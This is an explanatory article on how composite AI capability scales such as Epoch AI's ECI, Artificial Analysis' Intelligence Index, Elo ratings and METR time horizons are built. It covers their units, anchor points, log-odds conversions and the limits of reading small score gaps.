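# Interpreting units and anchor points on composite AI capability scales

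## What a composite capability scale is and what kinds of numbers it can hold

A composite capability scale gives each AI model a single number that summarises its results on many benchmarks, contests or timed tasks. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, such as a few thousand exam questions or several hundred faults to repair in real software. People use composite scales to rank models and to follow progress over years in which almost every individual test has changed.

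Publishers build these scales quite differently, so a one-point gain on one has little relation to a one-point gain on another. The scales also differ in which comparisons they support. Some support only a ranking, on others the size of a gap between scores is also meaningful, and on a few it makes sense to call one score twice another.

### Why single benchmarks run out

Most benchmarks yield a percentage, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that models of widely different ability earn nearly the same score near either limit. For example, a test of school arithmetic separates weak models from middling ones, but every strong model scores about 100%. On a test of research mathematics, every weak model scores about 0%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the leading models have reached the top of it.

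This can happen quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam with questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Models saturated it, and in early 2025 its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model at its release scored 13.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%. Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On its hardest tier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% later that year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

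When a test is no longer useful and is replaced, scores on the old and new tests can't be compared directly, because the percentages alone don't show how much harder the new test is. Old models are rarely run on the new test either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats every evaluation as a table with one row per model and one column per question, but in practice some cells are empty. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that adds new problems over time, has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells hold a result, because older models were tested on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems.

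The holes make simple averaging treacherous. Take three imaginary models and two tests:

| Model | Old test | New test | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | not run | 60% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| C | not run | 70% | 70% |

The average puts B last, although B beat A by 30 points on the only test that both of them took. A publisher can avoid this by running every model on the same tests, but that becomes expensive and eventually impossible as companies withdraw old models. Alternatively, because B took both tests, the publisher can use its two scores to work out how much harder the new test is.

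Any such summary loses information. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the overall score of 166 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had on Epoch AI's index into 170 on the mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167. Someone choosing a model to write code by overall score would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

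### Four kinds of composite scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for human exams that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. The ECI treats AI models as the test-takers and whole benchmarks as the questions. Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, from all the scores it has, and gives a model a number only if the model has results on at least four benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has the highest score, 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's, at 169. Astra's score rose from 166 to 169, which could happen without any change in the model, because Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores as new results arrive. Epoch AI had also just revised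 its statistical method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average.

One kind of composite scale is a **weighted average of scores**. The publisher picks a set of benchmarks, multiplies the score on each by a weight, and adds the results. If a benchmark has a weight of one tenth, a gain of ten percentage points on it raises the total by one point, whether the model went from 20% to 30% or from 85% to 95%. The Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis is a scale of this kind. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put Inkling 2 Mini, a freely downloadable model from the company Thinking Machines, at 20. An unsigned blog post from June, Model Intelligence Tracker's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), listed Claude Fable 5 at 81 on the same index. The choice of tests and weights is a matter of judgement, and changing them makes a new scale, so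 subtracting one of these numbers from the other makes sense only if Artificial Analysis used the same tests and weights in both months.

An Elo rating, used in chess, is calculated from wins and losses, and the same gap between two ratings always means the same expected odds of winning. For language models, the contest is usually a comparison in which two models answer the same request and a person or another AI model picks the better answer. In June 2026, Model Intelligence Tracker gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1510 on Chatbot Arena, a public site for such comparisons, and 1932 on GDPval-AA, which rates models on knowledge work. The 422-point difference between those ratings has no meaning, because each rating places the model relative to the others in its own pool and the two pools share no common zero.

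A composite scale can express capability as a task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

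When METR introduced the time horizon measure in a March 2025 paper, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a press account of the update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the new task set includes much longer tasks than the old one. METR needed the new set because a collection of tasks saturates just as a single benchmark does. METR had warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the earlier set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

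The new reading also deserves some caution because, as Faisal notes, the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's older data and found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

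A model's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Temperature is a simple example of which comparisons a scale allows. The gap from 10°C to 20°C equals the gap from 20°C to 30°C, and the two gaps are still equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, so the ratio is no longer two. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, and on that scale 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

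| Type of scale | What carries meaning | Changes that do no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any order-preserving transformation | Cold, warm, hot |
| Interval | Order and the size of gaps | Linear rescaling: multiply by a positive constant, add another | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Order, gaps and multiples | Multiplication by a positive constant | Kelvin |

The middle column determines which statements about a score are legitimate. If a harmless change of the numbers would make a statement false, the statement describes only the numbering, not the models.

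For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI score of 130, GPT-5 has 150 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 174. If the ECI is an interval scale, subtracting 130 from every score and dividing by 10 gives equally valid scores of 0, 2 and 4.4. Fable 5.2's score is 16% higher than GPT-5's on the original scale but more than double it on the new one, so "16% more capable" isn't a meaningful claim. Gaps can still be compared, because the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 is 1.2 times the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 on both scales.

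If the ECI is only ordinal, squaring every score is also harmless, because it preserves the ranking. The three scores become 16,900, 22,500 and 30,276, and the later step is now about 1.4 times the earlier one instead of 1.2 times, so the comparison of gaps is no more meaningful than the percentage was. Any claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down compares gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale.

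Epoch AI presents the ECI as an interval scale. It says that absolute values are meaningless and that the scale is linear, so "in theory" a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Elo ratings are also an interval scale with respect to winning, because a 100-point gap gives the same expected odds anywhere in the table and the zero is arbitrary. Time horizons are a ratio scale of task length, because two hours is twice one hour. However, a model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as able as one with a one-hour horizon. A weighted average is a ratio scale of marks earned, but as a measure of ability it is safest to read it as a ranking, since ten more marks may be easy to gain on one benchmark and very hard on another.

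Even the ranking is uncertain. Using Epoch AI's revised method, Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

### Log-odds and the logistic curve

Item response theory, Elo ratings and METR's horizons all turn chances of success into positions on a scale, and they all do it with the same piece of mathematics. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

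log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the chance of success. Going the other way, from log-odds x back to a chance, gives the logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs from near 0 to near 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.37 to 1 | about −1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 88% | 7.3 to 1 | about +2 |

The curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends. Going from 50% to 88% is a step of 2 in log-odds, and another step of 2 reaches only about 98%. On this view, a gain of 10 percentage points near the ceiling can equal a gain of 38 points from the middle. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. This is the mathematical form of the saturation problem, in which a perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit.

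Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Doubling the odds adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, whatever the starting point. Similarly, task-length horizons of one, two, four and eight hours are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis.

Log-odds put the three imaginary models in a sensible order. On the old test, B's 90% is 2.2 in log-odds and A's 60% is 0.4, so B is 1.8 ahead. On the new test, C's 70% is 0.8 and B's 20% is −1.4, so C is 2.2 ahead of B. C is therefore about 4 units ahead of A, although they never took the same test. Adding these gaps assumes that a given gain in ability adds equally to the log-odds on both tests. Real benchmarks differ in how much it adds, so the ECI also estimates a slope for each of them. The method also assumes that the logistic curve is the right shape. Statisticians call the assumed curve a link function, and a different one would give somewhat different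 gaps from the same results.

### Anchor points

An interval scale can place zero anywhere and use a unit of any size, and assigning values to two points fixes both. The Celsius scale historically used the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, numbers it chose to get a convenient range. An anchor point is a model, human group or quantity whose fixed or known position on a scale gives meaning to the other numbers.

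Anchor points can fix the numbers on a scale without making them meaningful. The freezing and boiling points of water do both for temperature, because everybody knows what ice and steam are like. Claude 3.5 Sonnet works as an anchor for the ECI, but its score of 130 means little to a reader who has never used the model. Anchors alone, however many there are, also cannot show that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. A model at 140 is halfway between the two reference models in ability only if this holds.

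The anchors that people use for AI scales fall into several kinds:

- named reference models, as in the ECI;
- human players with established ratings, in chess or on the competitive programming site Codeforces;
- human experts, whose performance on the same benchmarks gives them a place on an index;
- task lengths, where the human working time is the familiar quantity;
- training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, which lets someone express a gain as the factor by which compute would have to grow to produce it with methods unchanged.

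## Converting one index point into expected test scores

An ECI score of 150 means little by itself. But the formula Epoch AI uses to estimate a model's ability from its benchmark scores can also convert an ability into an expected score on each benchmark. Comparing the expected scores for two abilities one point apart shows how much one point adds. The increase depends on the benchmark and on how close the model's score already is to 0% or 100%.

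### The equation term by term

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = σ( slope × (ability − difficulty) )

Ability is the model's ECI score. Difficulty is the benchmark's rating on the same scale, much as chess websites rate puzzles on the same scale as players. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the expected score is 50%. For example, a model with an ECI of 145 should score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.

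The slope is also specific to the benchmark. It is the amount that each point of ability adds to the log-odds of the expected score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the ECI, links the slope to the spread of difficulty among a benchmark's tasks. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, so scores go from low to high over a short stretch of the scale. Scores rise more slowly when a benchmark mixes easy tasks with very hard ones.

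The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve, which turns any log-odds into a score between 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues expected scores to rise roughly in line with ability except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard, and the logistic curve is a smooth version of that shape. Real scores may or may not follow it closely enough for equal steps to mean equal gains. Some benchmarks don't run from 0% to 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can hold a perfect model below 100%. On these benchmarks, the 50% point becomes the midpoint between the actual floor and ceiling.

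Taking the log-odds of both sides removes the curve:

log-odds of expected score = slope × (ability − difficulty)

Each additional point of ability increases the log-odds by the slope, regardless of the model's starting ability, and so multiplies the odds by e^slope.

### WeirdML and ARC-AGI

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21.

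GPT-5, at 150, is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML, multiplying the slope of 0.08 by 4.6 gives log-odds of 0.37, which the logistic curve converts to an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI, the slope is 0.21, so the log-odds are 0.97 and the expected score is 72%.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
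| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

(Anyone checking by hand will get 24% rather than 25% for ARC-AGI at 140, presumably because Epoch AI used an unrounded slope.)

The last row is calculated from log-odds. A score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39 and a score of 80% has log-odds of +1.39, a difference of 2.77. Dividing that by 0.08 log-odds per index point gives about 35 points, and dividing it by 0.21 gives about 13.

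A single point multiplies the odds of success by e^0.08, or about 1.08, on WeirdML and by e^0.21, or about 1.23, on ARC-AGI. What this does to the score depends on where the model starts:

| Starting score | Gain from one ECI point on WeirdML | Gain from one ECI point on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 percentage points | 5.2 percentage points |
| 80% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

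The gains also shrink as scores approach 0%. With these slopes, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, should score about 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. One more point would add about 0.6 percentage points on WeirdML and 0.05 on ARC-AGI. The ECI can still distinguish between models at that level only because it includes harder benchmarks, on which they score closer to 50%.

The table also shows that which of two benchmarks is harder can depend on the model's capability. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 and easier for a model at 150.

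### Why a point has no fixed value in log-odds

The simplest model in item response theory has no slopes. It is called the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, or the one-parameter model, because each question has only a difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

Under this model, if one test-taker scores one unit higher than another, their odds of answering any given question correctly are e (about 2.7) times as high. If the weaker one has a 50% chance on a question, the stronger one has a 73% chance, and if the weaker one has 10%, the stronger one has 23%. Because the odds ratio is the same for every question, a unit means the same thing on any test. Elo ratings have the same property, with opponents in place of questions.

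The ECI uses the two-parameter model, which gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, because scores rise faster with capability on some benchmarks than on others. With a common slope of 0.13, for example, the formula would give GPT-5 about 65% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, instead of 59% and 72%.

The drawback is that a gap in ability no longer adds the same log-odds on every benchmark. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 multiply the odds of success by about 5 on a benchmark like WeirdML and by about 67 on one like ARC-AGI. But within any one benchmark, each point still multiplies the odds by the same factor across the whole scale, so a 10-point gap always adds twice the log-odds of a 5-point gap.

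Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's unit or zero, so someone has to choose both. Ho and colleagues point out that expected scores don't change if you multiply every ability and difficulty by a constant and divide every slope by it. Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues gave a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, so a one-unit increase in ability raises the log-odds of the expected WinoGrande score by 1.

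Epoch AI now starts from a raw scale on which the benchmark slopes have a geometric mean of 1, so one raw unit adds one log-odds on a typical benchmark. It then rescales and shifts the raw scale to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore one twentieth of the distance between those two models, and its effect on expected scores depends on the benchmark. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two models were 0.84 units apart, so a twentieth of that distance was about 0.04 log-odds on WinoGrande, roughly half of what a point adds on WeirdML.

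### How Epoch AI estimates the numbers

The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and most models have results on only some of them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four in five model-benchmark pairs had no score. The fit has to estimate every ability, difficulty and slope at the same time from this incomplete data.

Ho and colleagues used least squares, which finds the one set of values whose expected scores come closest to the real ones. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method, which weights every plausible set of values by how well it accounts for the scores. The method starts from vague assumptions, called priors, under which every ability between −50 and 50 on the raw scale is equally likely. It uses no information about a model's release date, developer or training compute.

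The method also needs an assumption about how far a real score can stray from the expected one. Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own noise level, which is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. The noise shrinks towards both ends:

standard deviation = 2 × noise level × √( expected score × (1 − expected score) )

Epoch AI's priors centre on a noise level that gives scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50% and 4.4 points around 95%. The curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks, so high scores still give less information about ability. At this noise level, one ARC-AGI score near 50% would locate a model's ability with a standard deviation of about 2 ECI points, and one near 95% with a standard deviation of more than 4. On WeirdML the figures would be 5 and 11. The fit therefore gives "more weight to the benchmarks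 that carry the most signal", according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. This difference in precision is also why the four-benchmark minimum now requires at least four of a model's scores to lie between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI models scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes these scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on this choice. Suppose a model gets every question right on a benchmark with a noise level of 10 points. Recording the score as 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes the evidence for an expected score of 99%, as against 95%, about nine times stronger. This arbitrary choice can therefore raise the estimated ability of models that have saturated several benchmarks.

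The fit produces thousands of draws, each a complete set of abilities, difficulties and slopes. More plausible sets appear more often. Epoch AI rescales every draw so that the two anchor models keep their fixed scores. A model's ECI is its average score over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the model's ability lies in that interval.

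### Expected scores and actual scores

The formula gives an average, and individual models can be far from it. In data Epoch AI published from an earlier fit, seven models had ECI scores within 0.7 points of one another, all close to 130. Their scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American high-school mathematics competition, ranged from 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 29% for GPT-4.1 nano. Epoch AI warns that the shaded bands around its expected-score curves cover the expected score, not the result of any one model.

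A given gain in ECI also corresponds to score gains that differ widely from one benchmark to another. In the same data, OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of 144.3 and GPT-5 had 149.6, both on their high settings. From o3 to GPT-5, scores rose from 84% to 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and from 10% to 27% on FrontierMath.

Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in real scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

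Conversions are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near 0%, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, models would reach 50% at a lower index score than the formula predicts.

### What a point on an averaged index is made of

On a weighted average, a point is a fixed amount of marks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations with weights between 5% and 15%. Dividing one point by the weight gives the rise in a single score that would add one point to the index:

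| Evaluation | Weight | Rise worth one index point | Roughly how many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | 10 percentage points | 4 of 40 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 6.7 | 5 of 70 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 10% | 10 | 7 of 66 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% | 6.7 | 9 of 132 |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | 20 | 20 of 100 |
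| HLE-Diamond (exam questions) | 10% | 10 | 100 of 1,000 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 5% | 20 | 131 of 657 |

A one-point lead on the index may come from four physics problems or from 131 office workflows. It may also be the net result of a gain and a loss, as when a model gains 20 percentage points on CritPt, loses 10 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and ends up one index point higher.

The two remaining evaluations are AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, and 5% of the index depends on its hallucination rate, which measures false answers. A model can gain one index point by lowering that rate by 20 percentage points, even if it answers no more questions correctly. AA-Briefcase, with a weight of 15%, uses an Elo rating from comparisons between models, so part of the index depends on which other models were in the pool. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style benchmarks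 out of the ECI because the ECI formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

Anyone with the nine scores can recompute an averaged index and see where a lead came from, but the total doesn't give an expected score on any of the nine. The ECI does predict those scores, though its predictions can be wrong. The two also treat nearly saturated benchmarks differently. A weighted average counts a rise from 85% to 95% the same as one from 20% to 30%, but the first is more than twice as large in log-odds.

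Scores from different versions of an index are not in the same unit. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model at 65, the highest of 74 models, while Model Intelligence Tracker listed its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, at 81 in June. Anthropic's models almost certainly didn't get worse. Artificial Analysis now lists Terminal-Bench 2.1, FrontierCode 1.1 and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests, and harder tests lower every model's total.

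### Reading a lead of one or two points

Leads at the top of the ECI are often this small. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-5.6 Sol was at 162, two points behind Claude Fable 5.1, which was itself two points behind GPT-6 Astra. The intervals that Epoch AI published for earlier leading models, before the Bayesian revision, are wider than those gaps:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
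| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

The first four rows come from Epoch AI's study of the frontier trend, and the last comes from its study of acceleration. The widths range from about 3 to 7 points.

A common shortcut is to call two models tied if their intervals overlap, but this is too strict. Assume that the errors on two models are independent and bell-shaped. The chance that the model with the higher score really is more capable is then:

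| Lead in ECI points | Both intervals 3 points wide | Both intervals 5 points wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 82% |
| 3 | 99% | 92% |
| 5 | over 99% | 99% |

With intervals 3 points wide, a two-point lead leaves a clear overlap and still means a 94% chance of being ahead.

Assuming independent errors is also wrong for models far above the anchors, and correcting this usually strengthens the evidence that the leader is ahead. Epoch AI's intervals describe a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so uncertainty about the distance between those two stretches or shrinks the whole scale above them. If the true distance were 5% shorter than the estimate, Claude Fable 5.2 would move from 174 to 176.3 and GPT-6 Astra from 169 to 171.1. Both would gain more than two points, but the lead would grow only from 5 to 5.3.

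It is therefore better to compare two models within each draw and count how often one is ahead. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison of models as one of the new method's benefits. The 72% chance, mentioned earlier, that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 is this kind of comparison, and it leaves about a one in four chance that the order is reversed. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the ECI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Readers would need the same kind of probability to judge how secure their order is.

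Both scores must come from the same edition of the index. Lee's figure for Claude Fable 5.1 was 164, but *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026 listed it at 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Comparing Argon's 166 with Lee's 166 for GPT-6 Astra would make the two look level, but the October list had Astra ahead of Argon, tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5.

Even a real two-point lead is a weak predictor of which model will score higher on a particular benchmark. If two models score on either side of 50%, a two-point lead corresponds to a gap of about 4 percentage points on WeirdML and 10 on ARC-AGI. With a noise level of 10 percentage points for each model, the more capable one would score higher about 61% of the time on WeirdML and about 77% on ARC-AGI.

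## Checking whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability

Epoch AI illustrates an interval scale by saying that a 10-point jump is as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. This is partly true by construction, because the formula makes every ECI point add the same log-odds on a given benchmark. But the formula assumes, without showing, that equal additions to the log-odds are equal gains in ability. Epoch AI relies on this assumption when it treats a change in the yearly gain as progress speeding up or slowing down, although it warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index.

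With WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and difficulty of 145.4, the formula gives expected scores of 2.6% at an ECI of 100, 5.6% at 110, 39% at 140 and 59% at 150. If equal steps on the ECI mean equal gains in ability, then gaining 3 percentage points near the bottom of WeirdML is as large an improvement as gaining 20 points in the middle.

A different curve gives a different answer from the same scores. Suppose the rise from 39% to 59% still counts as 10 points. If scores follow the normal curve, the running total of the bell shape, the rise from 2.6% to 5.6% is worth about 7 points. If scores rise with ability in a straight line, it is worth 1.5 points.

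### The assumed curve sets the spacing

Run backwards, the link function turns a score into a position on the scale, so it decides how far apart two scores are:

| Link function | Position of a score p | Step from 50% to 95% | Step from 95% to 99% | Ratio of the 95–99% step to the 50–95% step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln( p / (1 − p) ) | 2.94 | 1.65 | 56% |
| Normal (probit) | point below which a share p of the bell curve lies | 1.64 | 0.68 | 41% |
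| Complementary log-log | ln( −ln(1 − p) ) | 1.46 | 0.43 | 29% |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | p | 0.45 | 0.04 | 9% |

Each curve has its own unit, so only the last column allows comparisons between rows. The normal curve approaches 100% faster than the logistic curve, so going from 95% to 99% takes less extra ability. The complementary log-log curve is lopsided because it leaves 0% slowly and reaches 100% quickly.

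On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, going from 50% to 95% takes 14 ECI points. If that distance is the same for every curve, going from 95% to 99% takes another 7.9 points on the logistic curve, 5.8 on the normal curve, 4.1 on the complementary log-log curve and 1.2 on the straight line. Depending on the curve, a reader comparing models at 95% and 99% could report a gap worth several months of progress or almost none.

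The curves disagree much less in the middle of the score range. The step from 65% to 80% is 24% longer than the step from 50% to 65% on the logistic curve, 18% longer on the normal curve, 3% longer on the complementary log-log curve and the same length on the straight line. An index therefore depends much less on the choice of curve if each model has several benchmarks on which it scores neither very high nor very low.

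### What the scores can reveal about the curve

Ho and colleagues tested the choice by refitting their index with the cut-off straight line in place of the logistic curve. The straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve for 86.4%. AIC and BIC, two criteria that weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters, favoured the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues concluded that the two performed similarly well. However, these two curves differ the most in the table above, at 56% and 9%.

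Scores can in principle expose a wrong curve, because several models take tests of different difficulty. Suppose that the normal curve is correct and that one test is exactly one unit easier than another. Three models one unit apart could then score as follows:

| Model | Hard test | Easy test | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15.9% | 50.0% | 1.67 |
| Middling | 50.0% | 84.1% | 1.67 |
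| Strong | 84.1% | 97.7% | 2.09 |

Under the logistic curve with equal slopes, all three numbers in the last column should be the same. They differ, so the logistic curve is wrong here. But the only evidence against it is that the strong model scored 97.7% on the easy test, when a constant difference would imply 96.6%. That gap is smaller than the noise, since the typical noise in Epoch AI's priors gives scores in that region a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Fitting a steeper slope to the easy test could also hide the discrepancy.

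*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model of the ECI in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines an AI model's ability to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. The scores that would best distinguish one curve from another are also the ones that measure ability least precisely.

Chess has enough games to settle whether equal steps in rating mean equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) reports in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that chess ratings moved from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players beat stronger players more often than the normal curve predicted. There is much less data on AI models, because there are far fewer of them than chess players and most are tested on only a few of the benchmarks.

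### When every benchmark may have its own curve

So far we have assumed that every benchmark follows the same curve, differing only in position and steepness, but there is little reason to expect benchmarks to share a curve shape. Suppose, for simplicity, that every task has a fixed difficulty and that a model solves all the tasks below its own ability. A benchmark's score at any ability is then the share of its tasks that are easier than that, so the shape of the curve depends only on how the designers spread the tasks over the scale. A logistic curve means that the difficulties have a symmetrical, roughly bell-shaped distribution.

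If a test had 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, scores would climb to 50%, stay there while models improved a great deal, and then climb again. Fitting a logistic curve to these scores would make the flat stretch look like a period of little progress and the second climb look like a sudden leap.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) points out that a jump of 20 percentage points on a 300-problem set like FrontierMath means 60 newly solved problems. Mathematical ability may have risen sharply, or the model may have acquired a single skill that all 60 problems needed. The percentage is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at which problems the model solved.

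Giving each benchmark its own curve avoids assuming a shape, but at the cost of the spacing. Write the expected score on benchmark b as g_b(C), where C is ability and g_b is any curve that rises with ability. Now replace every ability C by C′ = f(C), where f is any order-preserving transformation, and replace every benchmark's curve by one that first undoes f:

g′_b(C′) = g_b( f⁻¹(C′) ) = g_b(C)

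Every expected score stays the same, so both versions fit any set of scores equally well. For example, the abilities 130, 150 and 174 fit no better than their squares. This happens in Mokken scaling, which assumes only that scores don't fall as ability rises. The method can rank models, but the distances between them are arbitrary.

The ECI derives distances on its scale by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as general ability rises. Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general ability in the same way, and notes that some of the score plots on Epoch AI's website look more S-shaped than others. The assumption may still be close enough to be useful, because a benchmark with many tasks of mixed difficulty tends to produce some kind of S-curve. The distances would be badly wrong only if the shapes differed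 a lot or changed steadily from easy benchmarks to hard ones.

### What would make ability an interval scale

The division into ordinal, interval and ratio scales comes from Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was responding to a British committee that had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. He proposed to classify scales by the operations behind them. (His fourth type, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts.)

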